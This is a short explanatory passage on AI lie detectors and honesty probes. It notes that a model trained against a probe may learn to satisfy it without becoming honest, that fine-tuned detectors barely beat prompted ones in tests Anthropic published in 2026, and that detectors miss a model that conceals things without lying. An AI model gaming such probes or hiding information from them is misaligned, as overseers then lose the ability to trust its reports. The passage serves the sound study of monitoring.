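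Training a model against a probe can also make the probe a worse measure of honesty, because the model may learn to satisfy the probe without becoming more honest.

Lie detectors may also do poorly on unfamiliar cases. In tests that Anthropic published in 2026, fine-tuned detectors barely beat models that were only prompted to look for lies, and larger prompted models often did better. The researchers also note that a lie detector judges only what a model asserts, so it can miss a model that conceals something without saying anything false.
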